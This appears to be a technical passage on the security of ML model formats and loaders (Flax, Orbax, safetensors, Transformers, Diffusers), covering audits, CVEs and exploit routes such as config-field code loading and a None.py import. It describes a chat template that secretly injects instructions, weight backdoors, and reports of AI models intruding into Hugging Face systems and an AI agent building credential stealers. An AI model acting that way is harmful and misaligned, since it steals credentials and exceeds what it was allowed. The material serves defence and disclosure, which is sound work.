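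For lists and tuples, the number of items must match exactly. For named tuples, the field names must.

A wrong value usually causes, at worst, an error later on. Flax's standard layer interface compares each parameter's shape with the one the model declares, so running `Tiny` with the 3×3 matrix would raise an error. Code that uses the restored dictionary directly skips this check. JAX also stretches arrays to matching shapes in many calculations, so a single number in place of a row of ten can produce wrong answers without an error.

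Text in a checkpoint is a more serious risk if the program acts on it. A Flax checkpoint can contain settings alongside weights, and a program might use a setting as a file path. The `log_path` variable in a TensorFlow checkpoint creates the same weakness.

An unreviewed write-up on Hugging Face, with blanks where its CVE numbers would go, presents Flax's failure to validate leaves as a vulnerability. The source code confirms that Flax doesn't validate them, but the write-up overstates the consequences when it suggests that an attacker could inject instances of malicious classes. Its demonstration passes Flax a Python dictionary created in the same program, whereas a MessagePack file can only produce the limited set of values that the decoder can build. A program can add the missing check in a few lines by comparing every leaf's shape and number type with the template.

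### Memory exhaustion and parser bugs

A false shape alone is not enough to exhaust memory. If the file declared w as 1,000,000×1,000,000 but still held 16 bytes, the buffer would contain only four numbers, and NumPy would raise an error when reshaping them, without allocating the four terabytes. A 2×2 shape with 64 bytes of data would fail the same way.

An attacker can instead fill the file with very small objects. MessagePack stores an empty list in one byte, `90`. In 64-bit Python that list takes 56 bytes, plus eight for the reference to it, so a 1 GB file of empty lists would need about 64 GB of memory. The template doesn't prevent this, because `from_bytes` decodes the whole file before comparing any keys. If the attacker put the lists under an extra key, alongside a valid `w`, Flax would drop them only after Python had built them all.

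The `msgpack` parser is usually compiled code, as is the part of NumPy that interprets the buffer, so either could have the kind of memory-corruption bug that affects other parsers. Upgrading Flax does not necessarily upgrade these packages, so a dependency checker has to cover `msgpack` and NumPy by name, as well as `flax` and `jaxlib`, JAX's compiled component.

### Orbax directories

Flax deprecated its older checkpoint functions in 2023, and Flax's *Save and load checkpoints* directs new users to Orbax, Google's checkpoint library for JAX. Orbax can save a model from many machines at once, a task for which a single MessagePack file is poorly suited. It works on PyTrees, JAX's name for nested containers of arrays, such as dictionaries and lists.

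This call saves w with Orbax's newer V1 interface:

```python
ocp.save("/models/tiny", {"w": w})
```

Orbax's *Checkpoint Format Guide* describes the resulting directory:

| Path in `tiny/` | Contents |
|---|---|
| `orbax.checkpoint` | Nothing: the file only marks the directory as an Orbax checkpoint |
| `_CHECKPOINT_METADATA` | JSON with the name of the handler for each item, timestamps and any notes from the user |
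| `pytree/_METADATA` | JSON with the name "w", the value type `jax.Array` and the shape |
| `pytree/_sharding` | How JAX had divided the arrays among devices |
| `pytree/array_metadatas/` | Array properties that each process recorded, for later comparison |
| `pytree/manifest.ocdbt` | The index to the array data |
| `pytree/d/` and `pytree/ocdbt.process_0/` | The array data |

Another Google library, TensorStore, reads and writes the arrays. It stores a description of w under the key `w/zarr.json` and the numbers under `w/c/0/0`. Both keys are in a small database, so no file has either name. A 2024 version of Orbax also compressed the numbers in this layout with Zstandard, a general compression method. Someone with a hex editor could easily find w's 16 bytes in a MessagePack file but may not find them here.

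TensorStore can read from many places, including cloud storage, and takes a specification of where to read. It would be dangerous if a checkpoint file could control that specification, but in that 2024 code, Orbax builds it from the checkpoint's directory and the parameter's name. However, the index refers to data in other subdirectories. Keras had to ban similar references in HDF5 files, so TensorStore's handling of a malicious index deserves the same scrutiny.

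### Whether Orbax imports types by name

The metadata for `tiny` contains this text, which looks a lot like an instruction to import something:

```json
{"item_handlers": {"pytree":
  "orbax.checkpoint.experimental.v1._src.handlers.pytree_handler.PyTreeHandler"}}
```

A handler is the class that saves and restores one part of a checkpoint. Orbax forms a handler's identifier by joining the class's module and name. If the loader imported whatever class the identifier specified, an attacker could change the identifier to make it import a different class.

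The code of the older interface points to a lookup instead. When a program restores a checkpoint without specifying its contents, Orbax passes the text to a function called `get_handler_type`, which belongs to a registry of handlers. If the name is missing, the loader raises an error and asks the user to supply a handler. If the program specifies the contents itself, Orbax chooses the handler from the program's arguments and does not need the name in the file:

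```python
checkpointer.restore(path, args=ocp.args.Composite(
    state=ocp.args.StandardRestore(template)))
```

Orbax restores each array, number or string with a type handler that the program has registered. To restore an instance of a custom class, the caller has to provide an example instance, much like Flax's template.

So restoring does not appear to import Python types by name. The evidence is good but indirect, because it comes from the code that calls the registry. The registry itself and the code that rebuilds the tree from `_METADATA` are in separate modules, and such an import in either would change this conclusion. For the V1 interface, Orbax's *CheckpointableHandler Registration* describes the same design, in which the running program registers its handlers. A program can also start with an empty registry and add only the handlers it needs.

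Registration moves the risk to the user's decision about what to install. *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, a checkpoint on Hugging Face, lists `openpi.training.checkpoints.CallbackHandler` as the handler for its "assets" folder. That class comes from the openpi package, not Orbax. Without that handler, a recipient who used the older interface to restore everything would get an error. The obvious fix is to install openpi and register its handler, whose `restore` method can contain any Python code. There is no sign that this checkpoint is malicious, but an attacker could publish a similar one along with a malicious package that supplies its handler.

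### Other weaknesses in Orbax

The older interface still reads MessagePack. Some Orbax checkpoints have a file called `checkpoint`, which Orbax's *Optimized Checkpointing with Tensorstore* describes as a legacy record of the tree structure. The PyTree loader looks for this file even when the newer metadata is present, so an attacker can add one to a modern checkpoint to make Orbax parse it.

Orbax decodes it with an adapted copy of Flax's functions. Unlike Flax, the copy raises an error for an unknown extension code. It also adds an extension type for tuples, and the decoder calls itself for each nested tuple. A file with thousands of nested tuples could make the decoder fail, and perhaps crash the process.

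Orbax limits how much data it restores at once, to 96 GB by default. That default is meant for large training machines and would not protect a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The limit also covers only the data being restored at any moment, so a large enough checkpoint can fill memory anyway. An attacker can use compression to make such a checkpoint small on disk, since a huge array of zeros compresses to very little.

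Orbax can handle a mismatched shape differently from Flax. According to Orbax's *checkpoint.type handlers*, Orbax pads the saved array with zeros if the program requests a larger shape, and truncates it if the program requests a smaller one. The array then loads without an error but may have the wrong contents.

The Hugging Face write-up that criticises Flax also reports a path traversal in Orbax. `CheckpointManager` handles a series of checkpoints and uses a step number to select which one to restore. According to the write-up, passing `../../tmp/secret_item` instead of a number makes Orbax read from outside the intended directory. This appears to be unconfirmed. Even if it is correct, a malicious checkpoint can't exploit it, because the program that calls Orbax supplies the step. It would matter for a web service that lets strangers choose the step. The write-up also mentions arbitrary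 code execution but does not demonstrate it.

### Exported JAX functions

Neither Flax's format nor an ordinary Orbax checkpoint stores the multiplication in `Tiny`. JAX's `jax.export` module does. It traces a function into StableHLO, a language of tensor operations that compilers for different processors can read. For the example model, the stored program looks roughly like this:

```
func @main(%x: tensor<1x2xf32>) -> tensor<1x2xf32> {
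  %w = constant dense<[[1.0, 2.0], [3.0, 4.0]]>
  %y = dot_general %x, %w
  return %y
}
```

A recipient loads the file with `jax.export.deserialize` and runs it with `.call(x)`. They don't need the `Tiny` class, so they lose the protection of supplying their own code. The file's author decides what the program computes and how long it takes. An infinite loop would hang the recipient's process at run time, and inspecting the weights would not reveal it.

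An exported function can still do much less than a TensorFlow SavedModel. StableHLO's ordinary operations perform calculations on tensors, and none corresponds to TensorFlow's `ReadFile` or `WriteFile`. The main exception is `custom_call`, which runs a compiled function that the recipient's process has registered under a given name. As with TensorFlow's custom operations, the file supplies the name and arguments but not the code.

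JAX itself registers some of the functions that custom calls can invoke, for example for linear algebra. To preserve compatibility, JAX by default refuses to export models with custom calls whose behaviour it doesn't promise to keep stable. An attacker can avoid this check by writing the file with another tool, and might then pass a registered function arguments that its developers never expected.

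JAX users can also export to SavedModel. Orbax's *Checkpointing and Exporting JAX Models* shows how to train a small Flax model, save its checkpoints with Orbax, and convert the model with a companion package, `orbax-export`. The exported model needs the same precautions as any other SavedModel, even if its publisher describes it as a JAX model.

### JAX weights in pickles

Some authors skip these formats and pickle the dictionary of parameters, since Python needs only one line for it:

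```python
params = pickle.load(open("params.pkl", "rb"))
```

This call is as dangerous as `torch.load` with `weights_only=False`, and JAX has no equivalent of `weights_only=True`. The words "JAX" or "Flax" in a model's description therefore don't show whether its weights are in a pickle.

A checkpoint can contain a hidden pickle even if it stores its arrays in another format. eformer, a third-party library for JAX, pickles a description of how a model's containers fit together and encodes it as text using base64. It appears to save this text in a file whose name ends in `_structure.json`, where few people would expect to find a pickle. On loading, eformer decodes the text and passes the resulting bytes to `pickle.loads`. An attacker could replace the encoded text without changing any of the arrays.

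Publishers can avoid the problem by saving the same dictionary with `to_bytes` or as safetensors. Recipients can convert a pickle too, but they have to load it first, which runs any hostile instructions in it. They therefore need to convert it on an isolated machine and copy out only the new file.

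## Safetensors as a shared weight format

Safetensors is a weight format that works with PyTorch, TensorFlow and Flax. Hugging Face released it in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A file holds a table that describes each array, followed by the arrays' raw numbers. Like Flax's MessagePack files, it has no instruction for importing or calling a function.

### An 88-byte file

The specification from Hugging Face has three parts: the header's length, the header itself in JSON, and the array data. This is the whole file for w:

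| Position | Bytes or text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | The header is 64 bytes long |
| 8–64 | `{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` | 57 bytes of JSON |
| 65–71 | `20 20 20 20 20 20 20` | Seven spaces |
| 72–87 | `00 00 80 3F 00 00 00 40 00 00 40 40 00 00 80 40` | The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

The header length is a 64-bit number stored with its smallest byte first, so the hex bytes `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` mean 64. The header must begin with `{`. Offsets are measured from the start of the data, which is byte 72 in this example, so `[0,16]` covers bytes 72 to 87 of the file.

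The spaces are optional. Without them, the length would be 57 and the file would take 81 bytes. The spaces make the data start at a multiple of eight bytes, which suits programs that use the numbers directly from disk.

A header can also contain a `__metadata__` entry, which Hugging Face's *Safetensors* page describes as free-form text. The library returns this text without acting on it, but Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT EXDIR 101* warns about frameworks that build Python objects from settings in a model's metadata.

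### What the reader checks

Hugging Face's reader checks the header before it returns any array:

| Check | Change to w's file that would fail | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The header is at most 100,000,000 bytes and fits in the file | A stated length of 10¹⁵ | Running out of memory while reading the header |
| No name appears twice | Two entries called "w" | Different programs loading different weights from one file |
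| The first array starts at 0, and each later one starts where the previous one ended | A second array, "v", also at `[0,16]` | Overlapping arrays and hidden gaps |
| Each array's length matches its shape and number type | A shape of 1,000,000×1,000,000 | Huge memory requests and reads beyond the data |
| The size calculation does not overflow | A shape of 4,611,686,018,427,387,908 | A false match in the length check |
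| The last array ends where the file ends | 100 extra bytes at the end, or a missing final byte | Appended files, and crashes on missing data |

Overlapping entries would let a small file use a large amount of memory. If a thousand entries pointed to the same gigabyte, a program that copied each one into its own array would need a terabyte. Because safetensors allows neither overlaps nor compression, the arrays in a file can't take more space than the file itself. An attacker can still exhaust memory with an enormous file, but has to upload all of it.

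The shape in the overflow row is 2⁶² + 4. At four bytes per number, such an array needs 2⁶⁴ + 16 bytes. A 64-bit counter wraps around at 2⁶⁴, leaving 16 bytes, which matches the size of the real data. The file reader now treats the overflow as an error.

The final check in Hugging Face's source code requires the last offset to be the end of the file, so it rejects files that are too short or too long. The version that outside auditors examined in 2023 lacked both this rule and the overflow check.

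### The Trail of Bits audit

EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the safetensors library, in collaboration with Hugging Face and Stability AI. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes the review, which two consultants carried out from 20 to 24 March 2023. They examined the main library, written in Rust, and its Python bindings, looking for ways to run code or cause an outage, gaps in input checks, and ambiguities in the format.

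They reported ten issues and rated none as high severity. Three were medium, three were low and three were informational, and they could not determine the severity of the remaining one.

The most notable flaw was that anyone could append data to a valid file. This allowed polyglots, which are files that are valid in two formats. For example, an attacker could append a `.keras` archive to a safetensors file, so that one program would load the harmless weights and another would open the Keras model. The auditors demonstrated the technique with their own report, a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive and contains four sample polyglots.

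Hugging Face fixed this by rejecting files with extra data at the end. An attacker can still make a polyglot by declaring an extra array whose bytes form a ZIP archive, but the header then lists that array by name.

The missing overflow check could make a program crash when it used an array. The consequences would probably have been worse in C, where the program might have read other memory instead of stopping. The auditors found no unsafe Rust code in the main library and rated its memory safety "strong", but its arithmetic, data handling and documentation "weak". Tests covered over 87% of the code's lines but rarely tried malicious input.

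A month later, the auditors judged nine of the ten issues resolved. The remaining issue was that the reader accepts arrays with no elements. Hugging Face banned these arrays but later reversed the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

"Resolved" sometimes meant a warning or better documentation. For example, Hugging Face's reader already rejected duplicate names, so the fix was better documentation for people who write other readers. Python's standard JSON parser keeps the last of two duplicates, while a popular Go parser keeps the first. A reader built on either could still accept a file that the official one rejects.

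The auditors also recommended adding a file signature and a version number, and eventually replacing the JSON header with a binary one. Hugging Face's current documentation still describes a file that begins with the header's length, followed by a JSON header.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That is accurate for the loader, but the issue of undetermined severity was that a script for converting PyTorch files could run an attacker's code. EleutherAI's list of important findings omits this issue. The title also overstates what a one-week review can establish. Trail of Bits cautions that its findings are not a complete list of flaws, and EleutherAI concedes that nobody can prove safetensors has no flaws.

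### Flaws reported since the audit

In June 2026, Snyk listed no direct vulnerabilities for the safetensors Python package. Two unconfirmed reports on Hugging Face describe related problems, one in the official library and one in an independent reader.

*safetensors-poc*, from May 2026, identifies a function in a development version of the Rust library that still multiplies dimensions without checking for overflow. For a shape of 2³² × 2³², the product wraps to zero, so the function accepts an empty array and the program later crashes. *safetensors-poc* also acknowledges that the library's file reader uses checked multiplication in its own validation. A malicious file would therefore probably fail validation first, and the flaw may affect only programs that pass untrusted shapes directly to the function.

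The other report concerns safetensors-cpp, a separate reader for C and C++ programs. *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* describes a 75-byte file that declares a million 32-bit floats but supplies only four bytes of data. One function checks where the array begins but not where it ends, and returns a memory address with no length. A program that relied on the declared shape would read almost four megabytes of unrelated memory. The official reader would refuse this file, so users of other readers need to know which checks those readers make.

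Files stored next to the weights can also create security risks. Publishers often split a large model across several safetensors files and add a JSON index of which file holds each array. OSV's *CVE-2026-65920* (2026) records that Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, followed paths in this index that led outside the model's directory, so an attacker could make it read safetensors files elsewhere on the disk. The flaw affects Diffusers versions up to 0.39.0, and upgrading the safetensors package does not fix it.

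### Loading the file in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Flax

In PyTorch, the library saves and loads a dictionary of tensors:

```python
from safetensors.torch import save_file, load_file

save_file({"w": w}, "w.safetensors")
weights = load_file("w.safetensors")
```

The modules `safetensors.tensorflow` and `safetensors.flax` have functions with the same names, which return TensorFlow tensors and JAX arrays, respectively. A program can also read one array without loading the rest, which helps when splitting a large model across several processors.

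Flax usually nests its parameters in dictionaries within dictionaries, but a safetensors header is a single flat list of names. A Flax user therefore flattens the parameters before saving them and restores the nesting afterwards:

```python
from flax.traverse_util import flatten_dict, unflatten_dict
from safetensors.flax import save_file, load_file

params = {"dense": {"kernel": w}}
save_file(flatten_dict(params, sep="."), "model.safetensors")
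params = unflatten_dict(load_file("model.safetensors"), sep=".")
```

The header now lists w as `dense.kernel`. If an original name contained a full stop, the last line would split it and create an extra level, so the separator has to be a character that the names don't use.

Sharing a file format doesn't make two models compatible. PyTorch's standard linear layer stores its matrix as `weight`, with one row per output, while Flax's equivalent stores it as `kernel`, with one column per output. Copying w from one to the other without transposing it would give (3, 7) instead of (4, 6) for the input (1, 1). The shape check would still pass, because a 2×2 matrix keeps its shape when transposed.

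Some PyTorch models have tied weights, meaning they use one array under two names, and a pickle can point both names to the same storage. Two safetensors entries can't share bytes, so a program has to store the array twice or save it once and reconnect the names after loading. The format also prevents the PyTorch leak in which saving a slice of an array saves its whole storage, because every byte in a safetensors file belongs to an array of a declared size.

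### Adoption and developers' views

Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) examined how existing projects on Hugging Face responded to the format in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*. They selected 1,032 model repositories created before September 2022 and still active in 2024. Of the 4,889 changes to model files in those repositories, 418 (9%) added safetensors files. Of these additions, 95.7% came from a Hugging Face tool that converts a repository's PyTorch weights and submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore.

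Of the repositories that adopted safetensors, 394 (98.7%) kept their old PyTorch files. Users who load the PyTorch file don't get the protection of safetensors. The two files can also stop matching if the owner updates only one of them.

Across Hugging Face, the tool had submitted conversions to 35,094 repositories. Owners had merged 13.9% of its pull requests and left 83.5% open. The merged share rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Hugging Face staff were much more willing to use the tool, and 93% of their requests were merged.

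The researchers suggest that developers may distrust the format or the tool, but the open requests are weak evidence of this. Anyone can use the tool to request the conversion of any public repository, so many requests probably went to owners who had not asked for them and may never have seen them. Only 27 requests had two or more comments from people. In those, owners mainly wanted to confirm that the converted model still worked, and some reported corrupted files or worse results.

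Casey and colleagues also classified 418 discussions (coincidentally the same as the number of additions) from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. Many were about practical matters, such as how to load the files. Developers also discussed pickle's dangers, but one commenter on a conversion request valued safetensors mainly for its speed. EleutherAI had advertised that safetensors loaded around 100 times faster on a CPU.

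Some developers said their models behaved differently after conversion to safetensors, and the researchers raise the possibility that the format damages weights. Their evidence consists of these complaints and includes no comparison of the weights before and after conversion. Safetensors stores raw values, so conversion mistakes, such as mishandling tied weights, are a more likely cause. Whatever the cause, publishers should compare the outputs of the original and converted models before deleting the original.

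The study's sample excludes projects that started after safetensors came out, so it can't show how new models are published. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues took a broader sample of 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 44.9% of them, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickles. Repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, but that figure doesn't show which file people loaded.

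By 2026, safetensors was the default format for distributing models on the Hugging Face Hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (8 April 2026). The post announced the transfer of the project's trademark, code repository and governance to the Linux Foundation, the PyTorch Foundation's parent organization. Hugging Face's two core maintainers still lead the daily work and sit on the technical steering committee. The file format and the library's functions did not change.

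Hugging Face is also working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch itself may save models as safetensors. This could reduce the number of new pickles more than conversion has, because many people use whatever `torch.save` produces. The project also plans formal support for number types smaller than a byte. These types complicate the size check because an odd number of four-bit values doesn't fill a whole number of bytes.

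### Converting a pickle can run its code

Converting a pickle to safetensors requires loading it first, which can run hostile code. The conversion script that Trail of Bits examined loaded pickles without `weights_only=True`. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and a confirmation prompt, but neither makes an untrusted pickle safe to convert.

An online service that converts strangers' files takes on this risk for everyone who relies on it. HiddenLayer reported such a weakness in Hugging Face's conversion bot, SFconvertbot, in *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024). According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a malicious PyTorch model let the researchers impersonate the bot, and an attacker could then send pull requests in its name.

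Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* quotes HiddenLayer's finding that an attacker could send malicious pull requests to any repository on the platform and hijack models that others submitted for conversion. The resulting file could be valid safetensors and still contain the attacker's weights. An owner who trusted the bot's name would have little reason to suspect it. Most of the additions that Casey and colleagues counted came from merging this tool's pull requests.

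### Backdoors in the weights

The reader does not check whether the weights are the right ones. If someone changed w's last entry from 4 to 5, the file would still have 88 bytes and pass every check. The library even accepts infinities and "not a number" values, as Hugging Face documented after the audit.

In a large network, an attacker can choose weights that work normally except when a particular pattern, called a trigger, appears in the input. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated such a backdoor in *BadNets* (2017). They trained a classifier for US street signs on images that included mislabeled stop signs with a small sticker. The network recognized ordinary signs well but classified stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. An accuracy test on ordinary photographs would not have exposed the backdoor.

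The backdoor also survived retraining for a different sign-recognition task, where the trigger still reduced the network's accuracy by an average of 25%. The backdoor is in the weights and needs no code in the model file, so converting the weights to safetensors would preserve it exactly.

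## Code and settings shipped beside the weights

A model repository on Hugging Face usually contains settings and text-processing files as well as weights, and sometimes Python code. An attacker can run code through these other files even if the weights are in safetensors.

### What `from_pretrained` reads

Suppose a publisher uploads w as an 88-byte safetensors file. Transformers can't build a model from that file alone, so the repository needs others:

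| File | Contents | What Transformers does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | The model type, layer sizes and other settings | Picks a model class and passes it the settings |
| `model.safetensors` | w | Copies the numbers into the model |
| `tokenizer.json` and `tokenizer_config.json` | Rules for splitting text into numbered pieces | Builds the tokenizer |
| `chat_template.jinja` | A template that turns a conversation into a single text | Runs it on each conversation |
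| `modeling_tiny.py` | Python code for a model class that Transformers lacks | Imports it, if the user permits this |

Users normally load a language model with two calls. `AutoModel.from_pretrained` reads the configuration and weights, and `AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained` reads the tokenizer files and the chat template. Hugging Face notes that the model loader prefers safetensors to pickle when a repository has both, but this does not affect the other files.

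### `auto_map` and `trust_remote_code`

For a common model type such as "llama", Transformers uses its own Python code. A publisher with a new architecture can supply the code instead, as Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* explains, and point to it in `config.json`:

```json
{
  "model_type": "tiny",
  "auto_map": {
    "AutoConfig": "configuration_tiny.TinyConfig",
    "AutoModel": "modeling_tiny.TinyModel"
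  }
}
```

The last entry refers to the class `TinyModel` in `modeling_tiny.py`. If the user passes `trust_remote_code=True`, Transformers downloads that file, imports it, creates the model and copies `w` into it. Since the import runs the file's top-level code, a line above the class definition could steal a password before Transformers opens the safetensors file. The user would still get a working model with the right weights.

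With `trust_remote_code=False`, the default, Transformers should never import these files. It uses its own code for that model type if it has any, and otherwise raises an error.

An older guide from Hugging Face tells users to read the code and trust its author before they turn the setting on. It also urges them to pass a commit hash, which identifies one version of a repository, as the `revision` argument. The default revision is "main", a branch that the owner can change at any time, so the code may change after a user reviews it. An `auto_map` entry can also refer to a class in a second repository. Pinning the model's commit doesn't pin that code, which needs a separate argument, `code_revision`.

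### CVE-2026-4372: a configuration field that loaded code

In 2026, researchers found several ways to run code while `trust_remote_code` was off. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes one that needed a single extra field in `config.json`:

```json
"_attn_implementation_internal": "attacker/fast-kernel"
```

This field selects the code for attention, a calculation in most language models. Transformers can download faster versions of it, called kernels, from the Hub. The attack worked in four steps:

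1. The attacker uploaded a Python package to the Hub as a kernel.
2. The attacker published a model whose configuration contained the field above.
3. When a victim loaded the model, Transformers copied every setting it didn't recognise from the JSON onto its configuration object, including this private one.
4. Transformers treated any value of the form `owner/name` as a kernel repository, downloaded the package and imported it. Nothing on this path checked `trust_remote_code`.

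Pluto's sample kernel included empty versions of the functions that Transformers expected, so the model loaded without an error.

The developers had anticipated part of this, so Transformers removed the private field when it saved a configuration and overwrote the public version of the setting when it read one, but it did not filter out the private field on reading. The field's presence in a downloaded `config.json` is therefore a good warning sign, because Transformers would not have written it there.

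Pluto reports that the flaw affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that also have the `kernels` package. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected and doesn't mention `kernels`. Pluto's range is more convincing because Pluto traces the vulnerable path to a specific change in 4.56.0.

The dependency on `kernels` greatly reduces the number of people at risk. Pluto counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions over six months, but only about 1.7 million of `kernels`. It argues that the dependency concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, because `kernels` is common on the GPU servers that hold valuable credentials. That may be true of the damage per victim, but the `kernels` figure is still the better guide to how many installations an attacker could have reached.

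Hugging Face released a fix in Transformers 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026. The library now ignores this field and a similar one when it reads a configuration. It also requires `trust_remote_code=True` for any kernel from outside `kernels-community`, an official organization on the Hub. The second change is more robust because the first only blocks fields already known to be dangerous.

The release notes mentioned a "security vulnerability" in one bullet point about kernels. The CVE record appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the fix, and until then dependency checkers that relied on CVEs could not flag the vulnerability.

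### Three CVEs in Diffusers

The Diffusers library has its own `from_pretrained` and configuration file, `model_index.json`. In Diffusers, a pipeline is the complete set of model parts, and a repository can supply Python code for a custom pipeline.

*FaceHugger*, a report by Zaban and Shani (2026) for the security company Zafran, explains that loading had two phases. First, a function called `download` read the configuration and stopped if it found custom code that the user had not permitted. Then `from_pretrained` read the downloaded configuration again, determined which Python file to use and imported it without repeating the check.

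CVE-2026-44827 came from this expression in the second phase:

```python
f"{custom_pipeline}.py"
```

If the user didn't ask for a custom pipeline, the variable was `None`, Python's empty value, and the expression produced the filename `None.py`. Diffusers then imported any file of that name in the repository. The check in `download` didn't turn `None` into a filename and raised no error. Zaban and Shani's `None.py` defined a thin copy of a standard pipeline, so the user received a working image generator and `model_index.json` needed no change.

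CVE-2026-45804 was a race condition in Diffusers, whose `download` function fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another. If the repository's owner added a reference to custom code between the two requests, Diffusers would import that code without checking it. The gap was about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests. Targeting a specific victim would be very hard, but the owner of a popular repository could switch the configuration back and forth and catch a small share of downloads. The attack worked only on files that the victim had not already cached. Passing a commit hash should have prevented it, since both requests would then have fetched the same version.

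CVE-2026-44513 covers three variants that a GitHub user called Vancir reported:

- The user loaded a model from one repository and a custom pipeline from another. Diffusers searched for the pipeline's code in the first repository, didn't find it, and imported it from the second.
- The user loaded a model from a local folder and a pipeline from the Hub. Diffusers never called `download`, so it never made the check.
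- The user loaded a local folder whose `model_index.json` referred to a Python file for one of the model's parts. Diffusers again skipped the check.

In the first two variants, the victim's own program must name the attacker's repository as the source of the pipeline. The third is more worrying because it affected people who took extra care. Someone who downloaded a repository, inspected its weights and then loaded it from disk could lose the protection that a direct download would have given them.

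Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, fixed all three by moving the check to the code that imports Python files. The Hacker News reports that the maintainers advise people who can't upgrade to search a downloaded repository for unexpected `.py` files before loading it. Version 0.38.0 still has the flaw in how Diffusers follows paths in a safetensors index, so users need a release later than 0.39.0.

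### Checking trust in one place and loading code in another

| CVE | Affected versions | What the attack needed besides a hostile repository |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x | The `kernels` package |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers 5.2.0 | A model of the LightGlue type |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | Nothing |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | A first download at the right moment |
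| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | A local folder, or a pipeline from a second repository |

Strictly, CVE-2026-45804 is the only Diffusers variant that is a "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaw, in which something changes between a check and the action it is supposed to guard. Zaban and Shani attribute all the variants to this flaw, but a repository with a `None.py` doesn't have to change, and loading from a local folder skips the check.

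GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* attributes the fault to the developers putting the check inside `download` rather than at the point where Diffusers loads code. An attacker could look for a way to trigger the import without going through `download`, or for a file that Diffusers treated as code only during loading. Similarly, in CVE-2026-4372, Transformers checked permission for the modules in `auto_map`, but its kernel loader could import code by a separate route. Pluto compares this with CVE-2025-32434, the TorchScript bypass of `weights_only=True`.

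In the LightGlue flaw, Transformers checked `trust_remote_code` in the right place but used the wrong value. LightGlue matches points between two images and loads a second model to find those points. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-5241*, Transformers read the value for that second model from the downloaded `config.json`. An attacker could therefore write `true` in the file to override the user's `False`. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10.

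CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) found that Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's Python files to disk before asking for consent. This is less serious than running the files, since the attacker still needs a way to execute them. Zaban and Shani found that Transformers sometimes checked one commit and then fetched the code from a newer one. That flaw affects users who have already set `trust_remote_code=True`, perhaps for a publisher they know. Transformers prints a warning about the new files but runs them anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem.

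Attackers have also exploited settings files in practice. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's processing machines, then took cloud credentials and moved into other internal systems. According to Elastic, the intruder got in through untrusted dataset configurations. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which were running in an evaluation with reduced safeguards.

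### Chat templates

A chat model's input should follow the layout used in its training, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The chat template adds these markers. Publishers write the template in Jinja, a template language with conditions and loops, so the template is a small program that runs before every reply.

An attacker can use a template in two ways. The first is to escape from Jinja into Python and run commands on the machine. Transformers renders templates in a sandbox that blocks this, but a server that uses ordinary Jinja lacks this protection. PulseAugur lists such a flaw (CVE-2026-5760) in SGLang, a program for serving language models, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

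A malicious template can also change the conversation. For example, it could look for the word "invoice" in a user's message and add an instruction to recommend a particular bank account. The user wouldn't see the added text, and a sandbox wouldn't stop it because templates are supposed to add text.

### Credential stealers built by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported a group of repositories on Hugging Face that used most of these routes at once. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) gives the details. The first repository, `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, looked like a version of a well-known language model but contained a credential stealer in place of working weights. It had three ways to start:

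| Route | What blocks it |
|---|---|
| Python modules named in `auto_map` | `trust_remote_code=False`, the default |
| Two malicious pickles with the extension `.bin` | `weights_only=True`, the default since PyTorch 2.6 |
| A chat template that tried to escape from Jinja | The sandbox in Transformers |

The stealer collected environment variables, which often contain passwords, and the access token for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. It saved them as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository, so a company that lets its servers contact Hugging Face would see traffic to a familiar site.

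JFrog has high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, built and tested the repositories. The evidence came from the agent's own machine, where the stealer ran by mistake fourteen seconds after the upload and published the agent's API key, database password and task list. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

Five hours later, the same account published `mistral-7b-utterance`, which had no weights. It relied on Python code, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no data stolen from a real victim.

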